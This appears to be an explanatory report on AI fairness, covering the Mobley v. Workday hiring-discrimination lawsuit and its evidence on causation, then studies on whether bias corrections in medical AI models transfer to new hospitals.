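A court may soon have to decide how much evidence an outsider needs about the cause. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools and got none of them. In September 2026 he and other applicants asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and that the AI may therefore reproduce past bias, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this.

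Workday has said that its tools do not make hiring decisions and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics" (Fortune, 2025). The pymetrics results show why the second point is not a complete defence, since those models did not use race either. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises several arguments the company added in November 2026. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim. It also says that the applicants' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

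The last argument would be stronger with rejection rates. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. When more than nine in ten applications fail, most applicants will report rejection or silence whether or not an algorithm is biased. Workday is right that there is a gap in the evidence on causation. To close it, the plaintiffs would need the applicants' scores and characteristics, and a record of which employers used the scores.

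The judge has let the claim that Workday's tools had a discriminatory effect proceed, but rejected the claim that the company intended to discriminate. She has also held that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). No court has yet found that the software discriminates, and no public information shows whether the cause would be the data, the labels, the design or the way the software is used. The next hearing, on whether the case can go ahead as a class action, is in March 2027.

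### Moving a correction to new hospitals

A hospital that buys a corrected system faces the problem Amsterdam had, because its patients may differ from those the developer tested the correction on. *Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma*, published in 2025, reports a fairly encouraging result. It describes models built to find patients with glaucoma, an eye disease, in one American university's health records and then tested on another's. The best one combined two models trained on rebalanced data, one with ambiguous examples removed and the other with artificial examples of the rarer diagnosis added.

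The combined model performed best at both universities and consistently had the smallest differences between demographic groups, although its accuracy fell at the second. The rebalancing was by diagnosis rather than demographic group, so it tested a fairness correction only indirectly. The patients also differed greatly. Of those with glaucoma, 21% were Black at the first university and fewer than 3% at the second. At most 30 of every 1,000 glaucoma patients at the second would therefore be Black. If the model missed glaucoma in 10% of those 30, the standard error of the miss rate would be about 5.5 percentage points, too large to show whether a modest gap between groups had returned.

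Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that systems for reading medical images used clues about patients' race, sex and age as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Several corrections reduced the gaps in error rates between groups at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest at other hospitals. Models that retained less information about patients' demographic groups tended to do better there. Because the researchers trained the models themselves, they could trace the failure to the shortcuts and to differences between hospitals. An auditor of a finished product could not easily do this.

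The cut-off for acting on a model's prediction can also fail to transfer. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, tested on the records of two health systems. Differences in patients and outcome rates distorted the cut-offs, so some groups benefited less than others. The paper recommends adjusting the cut-off for each group. A hospital can do this without the original training data, but it needs enough local patients with known outcomes, and treating groups differently may raise legal objections.

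*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI that reads pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a system at a hospital that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there typically fell by about 6 percentage points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found gaps of more than 5 points. None tested a fairness correction on new patients as they came in.
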